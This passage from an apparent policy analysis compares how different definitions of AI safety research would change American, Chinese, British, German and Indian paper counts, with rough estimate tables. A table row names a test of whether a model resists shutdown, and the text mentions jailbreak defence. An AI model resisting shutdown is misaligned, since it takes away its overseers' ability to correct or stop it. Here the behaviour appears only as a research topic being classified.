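| A test of whether a model resists shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The political filter is the hardest case to classify. ETO includes work that makes a system follow its developers' intentions, which could include a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects. It would normally leave out a filter for posts written by people, because that uses AI to address an outside problem. Concordia's 2024 collection includes FLAMES, which partly tests for Chinese values, so the collection might well include the political filter too.

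Only the jailbreak defence and the shutdown test clearly count under all four definitions. A comparison of countries limited to those two subjects would be the hardest to dismiss as a dispute over definitions. Nobody has published one, although open data on conference papers would make it possible, at least for the jailbreak work.

### Who gains and who loses

China gains most from its own government's definition, and ETO's figures for adversarial machine learning give a rough idea of how much. China has 8,984 papers in that category and the United States about 6,000. ETO hasn't published how many of these already count as safety papers, but for China it can't be more than about three-quarters. The table adds the remaining adversarial papers to each country's safety papers, assuming the overlap is the same for both countries.

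| Adversarial papers already counted as safety | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 17,800 | about 15,800 | about 2,000 |
| Three-quarters | about 13,300 | about 9,000 | about 4,300 |

The United States would still be ahead, but TC260's framework also covers privacy, data security, content filtering and attacks that use AI. China would need 2,000 to 4,300 more papers than the United States in those subjects to take first place. That seems likely, since China published almost 200,000 more AI papers overall between 2019 and 2024. The estimate is rough, partly because ETO's adversarial category is loose.

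Defining AI safety by the British institute's narrower focus should improve Britain's standing, because it has specialist groups, and weaken Germany's, because its output on the broad count includes work on cars and industrial systems. The effect on the two largest producers is harder to predict. Leaving out work on bias would remove more American papers than Chinese ones, since American authors appear on far more of the bias papers that Shrestha and colleagues collected. But the United States also has most of the leading developers, and no count of frontier safety papers covers both countries on the same basis.

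A definition based on trustworthy AI wouldn't put an EU country first. The United States has far more of the bias papers than any other country, including Germany. Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers is closer to the European idea of trustworthy AI, but no EU country was in its top five for 2025. China came first that year, after a reversal that is still unexplained, so it is too early to say whether the European definition favours China or the United States.

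There is even less evidence for India. Many of its papers might count under TC260's broad definition and few under the British one, but no source breaks down its safety research by subject.
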